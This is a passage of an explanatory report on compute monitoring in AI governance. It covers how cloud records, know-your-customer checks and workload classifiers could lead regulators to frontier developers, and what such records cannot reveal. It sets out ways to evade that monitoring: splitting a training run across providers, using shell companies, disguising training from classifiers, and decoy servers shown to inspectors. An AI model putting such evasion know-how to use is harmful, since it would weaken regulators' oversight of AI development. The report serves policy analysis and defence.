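# Compute monitoring as a trigger for AI developer oversight or a replacement for it

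## Computing power and the two roles of monitoring it

Compute monitoring means tracking the chips, data centres and cloud services that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. Compute is the usual term for computing power in the field. Training and running the most capable AI systems takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town, and only a handful of companies make or own such chips in bulk. Governments therefore have something physical to monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical methods for monitoring compute, describes it as the most prominent lever in both existing AI law and proposed international agreements. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places obligations on general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

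A regulator can use information about compute in two ways. One is to find the companies that deserve a closer look, and then examine their models, safety tests and security. The other is to manage the risk through the chips, so that nobody needs to examine the companies. The choice between them depends largely on what compute is, who controls it and how much of it an outsider can measure.

### Operations, training and inference

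An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer or have it carry out a task. Both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

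It is easy to confuse a chip's speed with the work it has done. Speed is operations per second; compute, in the sense that matters to most AI laws, is the total. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the A100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running flat out for a week performs

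3.12 × 10^14 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

A model's training compute is roughly the rated speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the length of training. A common legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A single A100 chip would need about ten thousand years to reach it, which is why developers use many newer, faster chips at once. Real jobs run below a chip's rated speed, so the calculation gives an upper limit on the compute a given set of chips could have performed.

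Developers spend this much because using more compute has produced better models. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow, a pattern described by scaling laws. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. There is still no standard method of counting it. Developers usually follow the main training run with fine-tuning and other improvements. Heim and Koessler would leave the compute used for these out of the count, but a recital of the EU's AI Act would include it.

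Companies also use their chips for more than training a single model. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference for customers and research and development. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. So a regulator who knows how many chips a company has been using can't determine a particular model's training compute until someone works out what the chips were used for.

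### From the chip factory to the developer

The supply chain for AI chips starts with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* confirms that the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells them. The most relevant buyer here is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI. TSMC makes chips that other companies design. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of all AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest.

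Most of the chips made in TSMC's advanced factories are not for AI. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced chip production, according to Epoch AI. But they used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and more than 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor into one unit. A regulator who wanted to count AI chips at the source would therefore do better to monitor packaging than chip fabrication, where processors for phones and laptops would far outnumber AI chips.

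Finished chips go into data centres, where ownership is also concentrated and becoming more so. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Firms like these are compute providers. Some rent their chips to outside customers through the cloud, some supply their own AI teams, and several do both.

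The developers are at the end of the chain. Epoch AI measures their compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. At the end of 2025, its central estimates were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. The labs at Google and Meta use their parent companies' chips, so the estimates for them are less certain. The range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Epoch AI cannot tell how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

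A chokepoint is a stage of this chain that few firms control and most developers depend on. ASML and TSMC are the narrowest chokepoints, but they are far from the developer and don't know how a given chip will be used. The cloud is a wider chokepoint but a much more informative one. A handful of providers sit between the chip makers and a great many customers, and each provider knows whom it bills and for how much. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a provider also has to distinguish developers from its other customers. Where the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google, the regulator can't rely on the provider as an independent source of information.

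Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The US government could therefore monitor most of the world's AI compute under its own law, but its monitoring would not cover the rest.

### What makes compute governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard account of why regulators should care about chips. It lists four properties that together distinguish compute from the other things a developer needs.

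Compute is detectable. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a building on that scale needs permits and a large power connection. They acknowledge that a determined owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are running in it.

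Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

Compute is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their rated speeds, and cloud firms already bill by the chip-hour. Nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated and likely to remain so for a while. The ultraviolet machines that print chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival source of chips cannot appear quickly.

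Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the finished model, as follows:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement and were not formally scored. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the others, including Heim and Anderljung, calls readers' suspicion about this healthy. Still, the ownership and manufacturing figures for 2025 support the claim about concentration. The last column of the table shows that the trained model, which is the thing that might do harm, scores low on both detectability and quantifiability.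 Part of the case for monitoring compute is therefore that it is easier to observe than the model itself.

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Cloud firms could report very large computing jobs to the government, or a public body could keep a register of who owns which chips. Allocation means steering compute towards some people or purposes and away from others, as governments do when they subsidise computing for universities or forbid the sale of chips to a rival state. Enforcement means using compute to make people follow rules. A provider could cut off a customer who breaks the law. More speculative ideas include chips that connect to only a limited number of others, and a cryptographic "start switch" for risky training runs that several parties would have to activate together. Sastry and colleagues disagree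 among themselves about which of these would be desirable, and they write that "governance of compute is not the whole story of AI governance".

### Trigger, check and replacement

In the trigger role, a regulator uses compute monitoring only to choose which developers to examine. The usual method is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or closer scrutiny begin. All judgements about safety come from the examination.

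In the replacement role, compute monitoring is meant to make it unnecessary to examine developers' models or safety practices. The regulator instead manages risk by controlling how much compute anyone can use, or what they can use it for.

Compute monitoring can also play a role between these two that gets less attention. The developer reports on itself, and the regulator checks the report against records from someone else, usually the compute provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers act as record keepers, verifiers and, in some cases, enforcers. Verification would include confirming that an AI system matches the properties its developer has reported. According to the paper, providers can probably already tell large-scale training from inference and add up the compute a job has used, without reading the customer's code or data. They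 would need that access to learn finer details, such as which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

An invented example shows how the two roles differ in practice. Larkfield AI rents 20,000 chips from a cloud firm, Northgate, each as fast as the A100 in the calculation above. At full speed, the chips perform about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP a week. If Larkfield uses all of them at that speed for one training run, the run passes 10^26 FLOP in its twenty-seventh week.

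Suppose first that 10^26 operations is a trigger. Northgate identifies Larkfield through a know-your-customer check and reports the job. The regulator asks Larkfield for its test results, security arrangements and release plans, and perhaps sends in its own evaluators. It doesn't contact a competitor that stopped at 9 × 10^25. What the regulator does next depends on whether Larkfield's model turns out to be harmless or alarming, and hardly at all on the number of operations.

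Now suppose the regulator uses compute monitoring to check what a developer reports. Larkfield has reported one training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, after which its chips served customers. The regulator asks Northgate for the chip-hours and the volume of network traffic. Chips that serve customers exchange data with the internet all day, whereas chips in training mostly read data stored nearby. If Northgate's logs show thirty weeks of full use and almost no outside traffic, the regulator can ask Larkfield why they don't match its report, though the mismatch doesn't prove that Larkfield broke a rule. If Larkfield had reported its operations honestly but lied about its safety tests, the logs would still have matched its report.

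If compute monitoring replaces oversight of the developer, the regulator might forbid any training run above 10^26 FLOP and require Northgate to stop the job at that limit. The regulator would track compute use through Northgate and would not need to contact Larkfield. The government would not ask what the model can do, how Larkfield tested it or who has access to it, because the scheme is based on the assumption that a model below the limit is safe enough to leave alone.

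With five or six developers at the frontier, a regulator can examine them all, so it matters less in practice whether compute monitoring triggers oversight or replaces it. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms and cheaper computing bring less well-resourced companies over any fixed threshold, which makes oversight increasingly costly. If monitoring is a trigger, each additional company requires another examination, and few people can carry one out. The number of large compute providers need not grow at the same rate, and ownership has recently become more concentrated. A regulator with staff for six examinations and sixty companies over the threshold has to raise the threshold, examine each company less thoroughly, or rely more on compute records. But those records become a poorer guide to a model's capabilities each year, because better algorithms mean that the same number of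 operations produces a more capable model.

Most writers on compute thresholds favour using compute as a trigger for oversight. Heim and Koessler call a threshold an "initial filter", and the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats it as a prompt for further scrutiny. Heim, Fist and colleagues say that their plan for cloud firms should complement rules on developers, not replace them. Others give compute a larger role. In a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity set out a "chips-first" system in which developers would register large training runs in advance and data centres would help check them. Writers at the AI Futures Project have since proposed using compute to slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants developers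 to publish audited accounts of how they divide their compute among uses such as capability research, safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would then cap the share that goes to capability research. Anthropic has started to publish figures on its own allocation, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators verify them. Even these proposals, the most compute-centred, would have someone look inside the companies. The Asterisk writer concedes that a compute regime is "only as good as the standards it enforces", and the proposals by Lifland and by Larsen and Dean rely on auditors.

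## How compute records lead to a named developer

For compute monitoring to trigger oversight, the regulator must be able to trace a record of chip use to a company it can contact. Banks already have to identify their customers, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government place similar duties on firms that supply computing power.

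### From the contract to the regulator

The process usually starts before the customer has used any chips. Egan and Heim point out that an order for thousands of AI chips costs tens of millions of dollars, that chips are scarce enough to need booking in advance, and that developers want them connected in one large cluster. Customers on this scale therefore tend to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider learns of most very large projects early. The provider may also have already checked whether the customer can pay.

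Under the proposed scheme, the provider would collect the customer company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. US financial rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. The provider would check all this against government registries and ask what the compute is for. If the customer sublets chips to others, the provider would look into them too, since the company named on the contract might only be a reseller.

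Cloud firms bill by the chip-hour (one chip used for one hour), so they already have a running total of each customer's use. Some customers might approach the threshold gradually by adding chips to an existing contract, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without having passed the identity checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because AI projects vary so much in size that most customers will fall far below the threshold or far above it.

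The last step is the report. In Egan and Heim's version, the provider keeps records on every customer above the threshold but reports only those that match a high-risk profile set by the government. Signs of high risk include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than current leading models need. This suits export control better than developer oversight, because a safety regulator would want to know about every company that crosses the threshold, including a well-funded domestic one with nothing suspicious about it. Once the regulator had the company's name, owners, chip-hours and stated purpose, it could contact the developer and ask about the model.

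### Converting chip-hours to operations

Legal thresholds count operations, so the provider has to convert its billing records. For audits of cloud firms, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add one factor to the calculation in the previous section: utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. The full formula is

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

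Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and suppose that it runs at 40% utilisation. In one hour it performs

10^15 × 0.40 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

or about 29 days on 100,000 chips.

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer from the previous section, rents 100,000 of these chips from the cloud firm Northgate. Northgate's 50% warning would come after about two weeks and its 80% warning on the twenty-fourth day, less than six days before Larkfield crosses the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report each customer's total twice a year. That may be often enough to enforce a cap on what a customer can buy over time, but Larkfield could start and finish its training run between two reports. A regulator that wants to contact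 developers before a model is finished would have to rely on the contract or on warnings that reach it within days.

Utilisation is the least reliable term in the formula. Customers can hardly falsify the number of chips or the hours, because the provider measures both to bill them, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. If the provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a standard figure or estimate one from power consumption. Suppose Northgate assumes 40% and so estimates that Larkfield has performed 10^26 operations after 69 million chip-hours. If the true figure is 30%, Larkfield has performed 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and if it is 50%, 1.25 × 10^26. An error of this size matters only for customers near the threshold.

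A larger difficulty is that the total covers everything the customer ran. Egan and Heim note that because developers go through many rounds of refinement, their total compute use could be two to four times what the training took. A customer with a total of 10^26 operations may have trained a model with only a quarter or half of that. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues treat a customer's total as an upper limit for any one job. The records are therefore much more useful for ruling out a large training run than for confirming one. A total below 10^26 at Northgate would show that Larkfield didn't train a model above 10^26 there, but a higher total wouldn't show that it did.

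### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues give providers a broader part than identifying customers. They describe four roles:

- As a securer, the provider protects its buildings, its networks and the AI models stored there from theft.
- As a record keeper, it stores information about who its customers are and how much compute they use.
- As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether their activity matches what they have reported.
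- As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off service to customers who break the rules, and might refuse it to developers who lack a licence.

Heim and colleagues rate record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible because cloud firms already do both. They are less confident about security. They write that current protection is probably good enough against opportunistic thieves, but not against well-resourced experts such as state-backed hackers.

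The provider would not judge whether a model is safe in any of these roles. If its records conflict with a customer's account, it can ask the customer for an explanation or refer the case to the regulator, which then investigates the developer. Heim and colleagues therefore call their plan a complement to rules on developers, not a replacement. The provider's verification role depends on such rules, because it can check whether a developer has reported a large training run only if a rule requires the developer to report one.

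Providers would also need supervision. Egan and Heim note that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

Privacy is a common objection. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, considers know-your-customer duties for cloud firms incompatible with other rules, including those on privacy. To address this objection, Heim and colleagues would apply the scheme only to the few customers who use enough compute for frontier AI. Nearly all of these are large companies, whereas laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. They also propose that providers share most records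 only when the law requires it.

The case for limiting a monitoring scheme to a few big companies is convincing for training but less so for inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the large, identifiable customers who commit to long training jobs with the huge number of small, often automated requests that finished models receive. Such a scheme can identify a model's developer but would miss most of the model's users.

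### What governments have required of providers

The US government came closest to such a scheme with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their cybersecurity measures and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Compute providers had to identify any foreign customer who used their services to train a frontier model and report that customer to the Department of Commerce. Early in 2024 the department proposed detailed rules for checking foreign customers' identities.

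The order left gaps even while it was in force. Its cluster rule applied above 10^20 operations a second, which equals 100,000 of the chips in the calculation above at their peak speed. A cluster half that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days without its owner having to declare the cluster. The provider's duty covered only foreign customers, so the government would learn of an American company's training run from the company itself. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the identity checks to domestic developers so that officials could compare the provider's account with the developer's.

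The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of April 2026, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and had no independent technical means of checking whether those figures were accurate or included every relevant run.

Providers' existing duties in the United States come from export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Avellar and Grunewald write that data centres BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips, known as Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

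A newer rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, concerns the customers of data centres. BIS (2026) says it is meant to prevent companies from getting around restrictions on chip exports by using the chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

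The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100-class chip from the earlier calculation scores about 16,000 with 16-bit numbers, so 750 of them reach the limit. At 40% utilisation, those 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore gives data-centre operators a strong reason to find out who owns even their medium-sized customers. But because it targets customers by nationality, it would not help a safety regulator find an American developer, however large its training run.

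### Telling training from other work

A bill for 69 million chip-hours looks the same whether the customer trained one large model or spent the month running models that answer questions from the public. To tell the two apart, the provider has to infer what the chips are doing from outside signals, which is called workload classification.

Some signals are crude, such as a request for tens of thousands of chips joined by a very fast network, which probably means the customer plans to train a model. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider ask such customers to declare what they are running, check the declarations with an automated classifier, and follow up when the classifier is unsure. They cite an earlier classifier that reached 95% accuracy on a public collection of more than 3,000 computing jobs. They warn that this accuracy might not carry over to real data centres, where software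 and hardware vary more. Even a 5% error rate, they add, may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether training can be identified from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It needed only a few seconds of data and no access to the customer's code, data or model.

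The classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar chips depended on which chips it had been trained on. Accuracy stayed above 90% when Rahman and Tajdari trained it on one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, but often fell below 50% when they trained it on a consumer chip and tested it on a data-centre chip. They found that a classifier trained on a representative variety of chips could detect training on new chip models without further adjustment. Their largest machines had eight chips, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier cluster.

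In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip by clamping a current probe around its power cables and taking ten million readings a second. Their main dataset has 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier used only power draw to separate training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for language models it was not trained on. Training stood out mainly because it includes a step, absent from inference, that updates the model's parameters.

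The two methods require different amounts of trust in the operator. Software under the operator's control reads a chip's built-in sensors, so a dishonest operator could report false values. An auditor can own the external probe and read it without the operator's help, but needs physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, so the method is still unproven on other hardware or across a whole data centre. Both studies found that classifiers catch deliberately disguised training less often than ordinary training.

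### What a flag is worth

An accuracy of 98% sounds like enough to act on, but the value of a flag also depends on how common training is among the jobs that the provider checks. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier caught 98.90% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Suppose that a provider applies it to 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training:

| | Training | Other work | Total |
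|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as training | 99 | 303 | 402 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,597 | 9,598 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier misses only one training run, but three out of four flags are false alarms. A flag therefore gives a regulator reason to look more closely at a customer, but is not enough to conclude that the customer was training a model.

The provider can improve these odds by looking only at its largest jobs. Suppose 100 jobs use more than 10,000 chips each and half of them are training. With the same error rates, the classifier would flag about 49 training runs and one or two other jobs, so about 97% of its flags would be correct. This assumes that error rates measured on machines with eight chips or fewer also hold for clusters more than a thousand times larger, which is uncertain. Still, the example suggests that classification works best after billing records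 have narrowed the field to a few very large customers.

The provider can also adjust how readily the classifier raises a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms so that it misses less, and a cloud firm to want fewer because it would rather not accuse paying customers. Whoever chooses the setting therefore partly decides which developers the regulator hears about.

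### Developers that own their data centres

All of this assumes the provider and the developer are separate companies. At Google and Meta they are the same company, so there is no contract between them and no bill from an outside firm. Egan and Heim suggest companies with enough chips to cross the threshold should monitor their own use and keep the same records as a cloud firm. They think this would probably require new legal authority in the United States. Heim and colleagues likewise argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its compute use internal.

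But extending the duty does not make the records independent. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a company that is both provider and developer has an unusually strong incentive to report falsely, because it gains from faster AI development in both roles. They give the same warning about close partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon. They suggest remedies including whistleblower protection, direct inspections and licences for providers. Inspections and licences would bring the regulator inside the company, although compute monitoring was supposed to let it oversee the company from outside.

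Even inspectors who count chips in person can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom US prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working copies, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of servers that had already left for China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work. They add that inspectors need a reliable list of the expected chips to confirm that the right ones are present.

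An external power probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp tested would be most valuable in a company's own data centre, where there is no independent provider. But it would show only what type of work the monitored chips were doing. To estimate the size of a training run, the regulator would still need to know how many other chips were working on the same job, and the developer is the most convenient source for that.

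### Projects spread over several providers

A developer can also divide its work among several cloud firms, none of which sees the whole. Suppose Larkfield rents 50,000 chips from Northgate and another 50,000 from a competitor, and uses them all for a single 43-day training run. The run takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but each provider counts only 7.5 × 10^25. Both would issue a warning at 50% of the threshold, but neither would report a crossing. Similarly, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers have long split larger sums into smaller deposits to avoid this, a practice known as structuring that Congress has made a crime.

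Heim and colleagues think structuring a training run would be difficult. Each new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer training the next one would need more than ten providers to keep its compute use at each one below the threshold, and few firms can supply compute on that scale. The argument is strong for a run of 10^27 operations but weak for one like Larkfield's, which is only 50% over the threshold and could be split between two providers to stay under it.

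Training across several locations has also become easier since they wrote. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, in more than one data centre, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity at a single site. Newer training methods can cut communication between sites by a factor of up to 500, so an ordinary internet connection might suffice. If one provider owns all the sites, it can add up the chip-hours itself, but if there are several providers, somebody has to combine their records. Kryś and colleagues judge that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is not keeping pace with the risk.

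Kryś and colleagues distinguish these projects, which one company coordinates, from decentralised training, in which volunteers or small firms contribute chips and nobody is in overall control. In decentralised training, a provider's records might lead to a contributor who supplied a small fraction of the compute and knows little about the project. This is not yet a problem. By 2025, start-ups had used chips on different continents to train models with about 10 billion parameters, but these models performed worse than others of similar size, and Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to keep leading the development of the most advanced AI.

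If one company is behind the project, providers could find it by comparing records. Larkfield would stand out if Northgate and its competitor both shared the names of customers who had passed 50% of the threshold. Heim and colleagues would also have providers record how fast each customer uses compute, since that rate can reveal a very large project before the customer's total at any one provider does. Avellar and Grunewald point to banks, which exchange warning signs of fraud. But cloud firms are competitors, and Egan and Heim caution that US antitrust law may restrict what these firms can tell each other about their customers. They ask the government to publish guidance, and note that it has already approved of companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats. They also suggest cryptographic methods that could help providers compare records while protecting customers' privacy.

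If Larkfield had signed one of the contracts through a shell company, even a shared list would show two customers with different names. The providers could connect them only if their checks on beneficial owners had led to the same people. Egan and Heim expect determined customers to keep trying to hide who they are. They suggest that government investigators could look into some of the largest buyers directly, because so few companies buy compute on this scale.

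## Safety questions that compute records cannot answer

Suppose Northgate's records have led the regulator to Larkfield AI. The regulator knows the company's name, owners and chip-hours, and may have a fair estimate of the operations used in its largest training run. The regulator still doesn't know whether the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, or whether anyone at Larkfield has checked.

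The table lists eight things a safety regulator would want to know at this point. The middle column covers the records that cloud firms already keep, including network traffic volume.

| What the regulator wants to know | What compute records show | What evidence would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which data went into training | That training took place, and roughly how large it was | The datasets or a log of them, and records of what the developer filtered out |
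| Which dangerous-capability tests the developer ran, and the results | Small inference jobs that look like any others | Test reports and transcripts, and outside testers with access to the model |
| How well safeguards prevent misuse | Almost nothing | Attempts by outside testers to get past them, and counts of requests wrongly answered or wrongly refused |
| How secure the model's parameters and the company's algorithmic secrets are | Perhaps an unusually large outgoing transfer | Security audits, trial break-ins and logs of who opened what |
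| Whether an insider could steal or sabotage something | Nothing, unless the insider runs a large job | Vetting records, rules on who can change safety systems, and staff interviews |
| Which models the company uses only internally, and for what | How much inference runs with little outside traffic | A register of internal uses, the permissions each model has, and activity logs |
| How the company handles incidents | Perhaps a job that stops suddenly | Incident reports, transcripts, and the dates on which the company told those affected |
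| Who can stop a release | Nothing | Written rules, board minutes and the history of past decisions |

Almost none of the evidence in the right-hand column comes from data centres. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) make a similar distinction in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, although they want governments to be able to halt AI development and see compute as the main point of intervention. They list capability reports, outside evaluations, inspections, in-house auditors and whistleblower channels separately, as "non-compute monitoring". They give reports, outside evaluations and whistleblower channels their top grade for technological readiness, meaning that there are no technical obstacles, and give monitoring mechanisms built into chips the lowest. If a regulator lacks the evidence in the right-hand column, the cause is more likely to be missing legal powers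 and too few staff than missing technology.

### Facts that pass through the chips

Some of the gaps in the middle column exist because of how providers work today. When Larkfield trains and tests a model, the training data and the test questions and answers pass through Northgate's chips, but Northgate doesn't look at them. Heim and colleagues explain that cloud firms design their systems so that they typically can't keep or inspect a customer's code, data or training settings. The firms' terms of service allow access only to keep the machines running or when the law compels it. Providers therefore can't currently verify training data or safety tests, and Heim and colleagues consider routine access to customers' code and data unacceptable.

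Confidential computing might let a developer prove one fact about a job and keep everything else secret. Many recent processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The chip can sign a statement about what it ran there, which the developer could use as proof.

Larkfield and the regulator might first agree on a test program, such as a set of questions about making pathogens. Larkfield would then load the program and its model into the sealed environment at Northgate. The chip would run the test and sign a short record containing the score and digital fingerprints of the test program and the model. The regulator would check the signature against a key from the chip maker, and so learn the score without holding the model. If the chips that serve Larkfield's customers signed similar records,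 the regulator could also check that the public is using the tested model.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques in working data centres. Proofs about training were less developed than proofs about tests. One method they cite for verifying training data requires the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier. *Beyond Training*, a more recent survey of mechanisms for governing inference, rates fifteen of twenty as based on technology already in commercial use. But it finds that they are this ready only if the operator cooperates, and that none of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

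Better techniques could therefore fill in part of the table, but they would still involve the regulator in the developer's business. Someone has to choose the test, decide what score is alarming and judge whether the score reflects the model's full ability. A regulator that does these things is examining the developer, even if it works remotely and never sees the model's parameters. Confidential computing would make that examination less intrusive, which might be a good reason for developers to accept it.

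### Risks that do not lie in a model

Better technology would not close other gaps, because the facts the regulator wants are not part of any computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give several examples in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, as part of a wider argument for regulating companies instead of models. A developer might guard a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds strong models of its own. It might fail to vet new employees, one of whom sabotages its safety-critical systems. Or it might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

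A compute provider is more likely to notice the theft of a model than the theft of an algorithmic secret. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A provider that meters outgoing data might notice a transfer of that size, unless the thief sent it out slowly. An algorithmic secret, such as a better training method, can fit on a few pages or in an employee's memory, so someone could steal it without using the provider's chips.

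Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe risks that come from combining a model with other models, people or systems. Suppose a company has a very capable autonomous model from which it has withheld knowledge of dangerous biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might be tolerable alone, but the danger depends on whether the company uses them together. If a developer uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the staff, strategies and other systems around it. Counting each model's operations would not reveal these risks, and neither would testing each model's safety separately.

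Compute monitoring could resolve only some of the questions about safeguards and internal use. A future chip might be able to prove that a filter is running, since that is a fact about a computation, but whether the filter is good enough depends on who is trying to get past it and what they want. A log could record which systems an internal model has access to, but somebody who knows the company would still have to judge whether that access is safe.

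### One model with two sets of safeguards

Some limits of compute monitoring would remain even if today's tools were perfected. A perfect monitor would locate every AI chip, identify every user, classify every job correctly and count every operation. It would not read code, data or outputs, because a regulator with access to those would already be examining the developer. Several events in 2026 give an idea of how much such a monitor would contribute.

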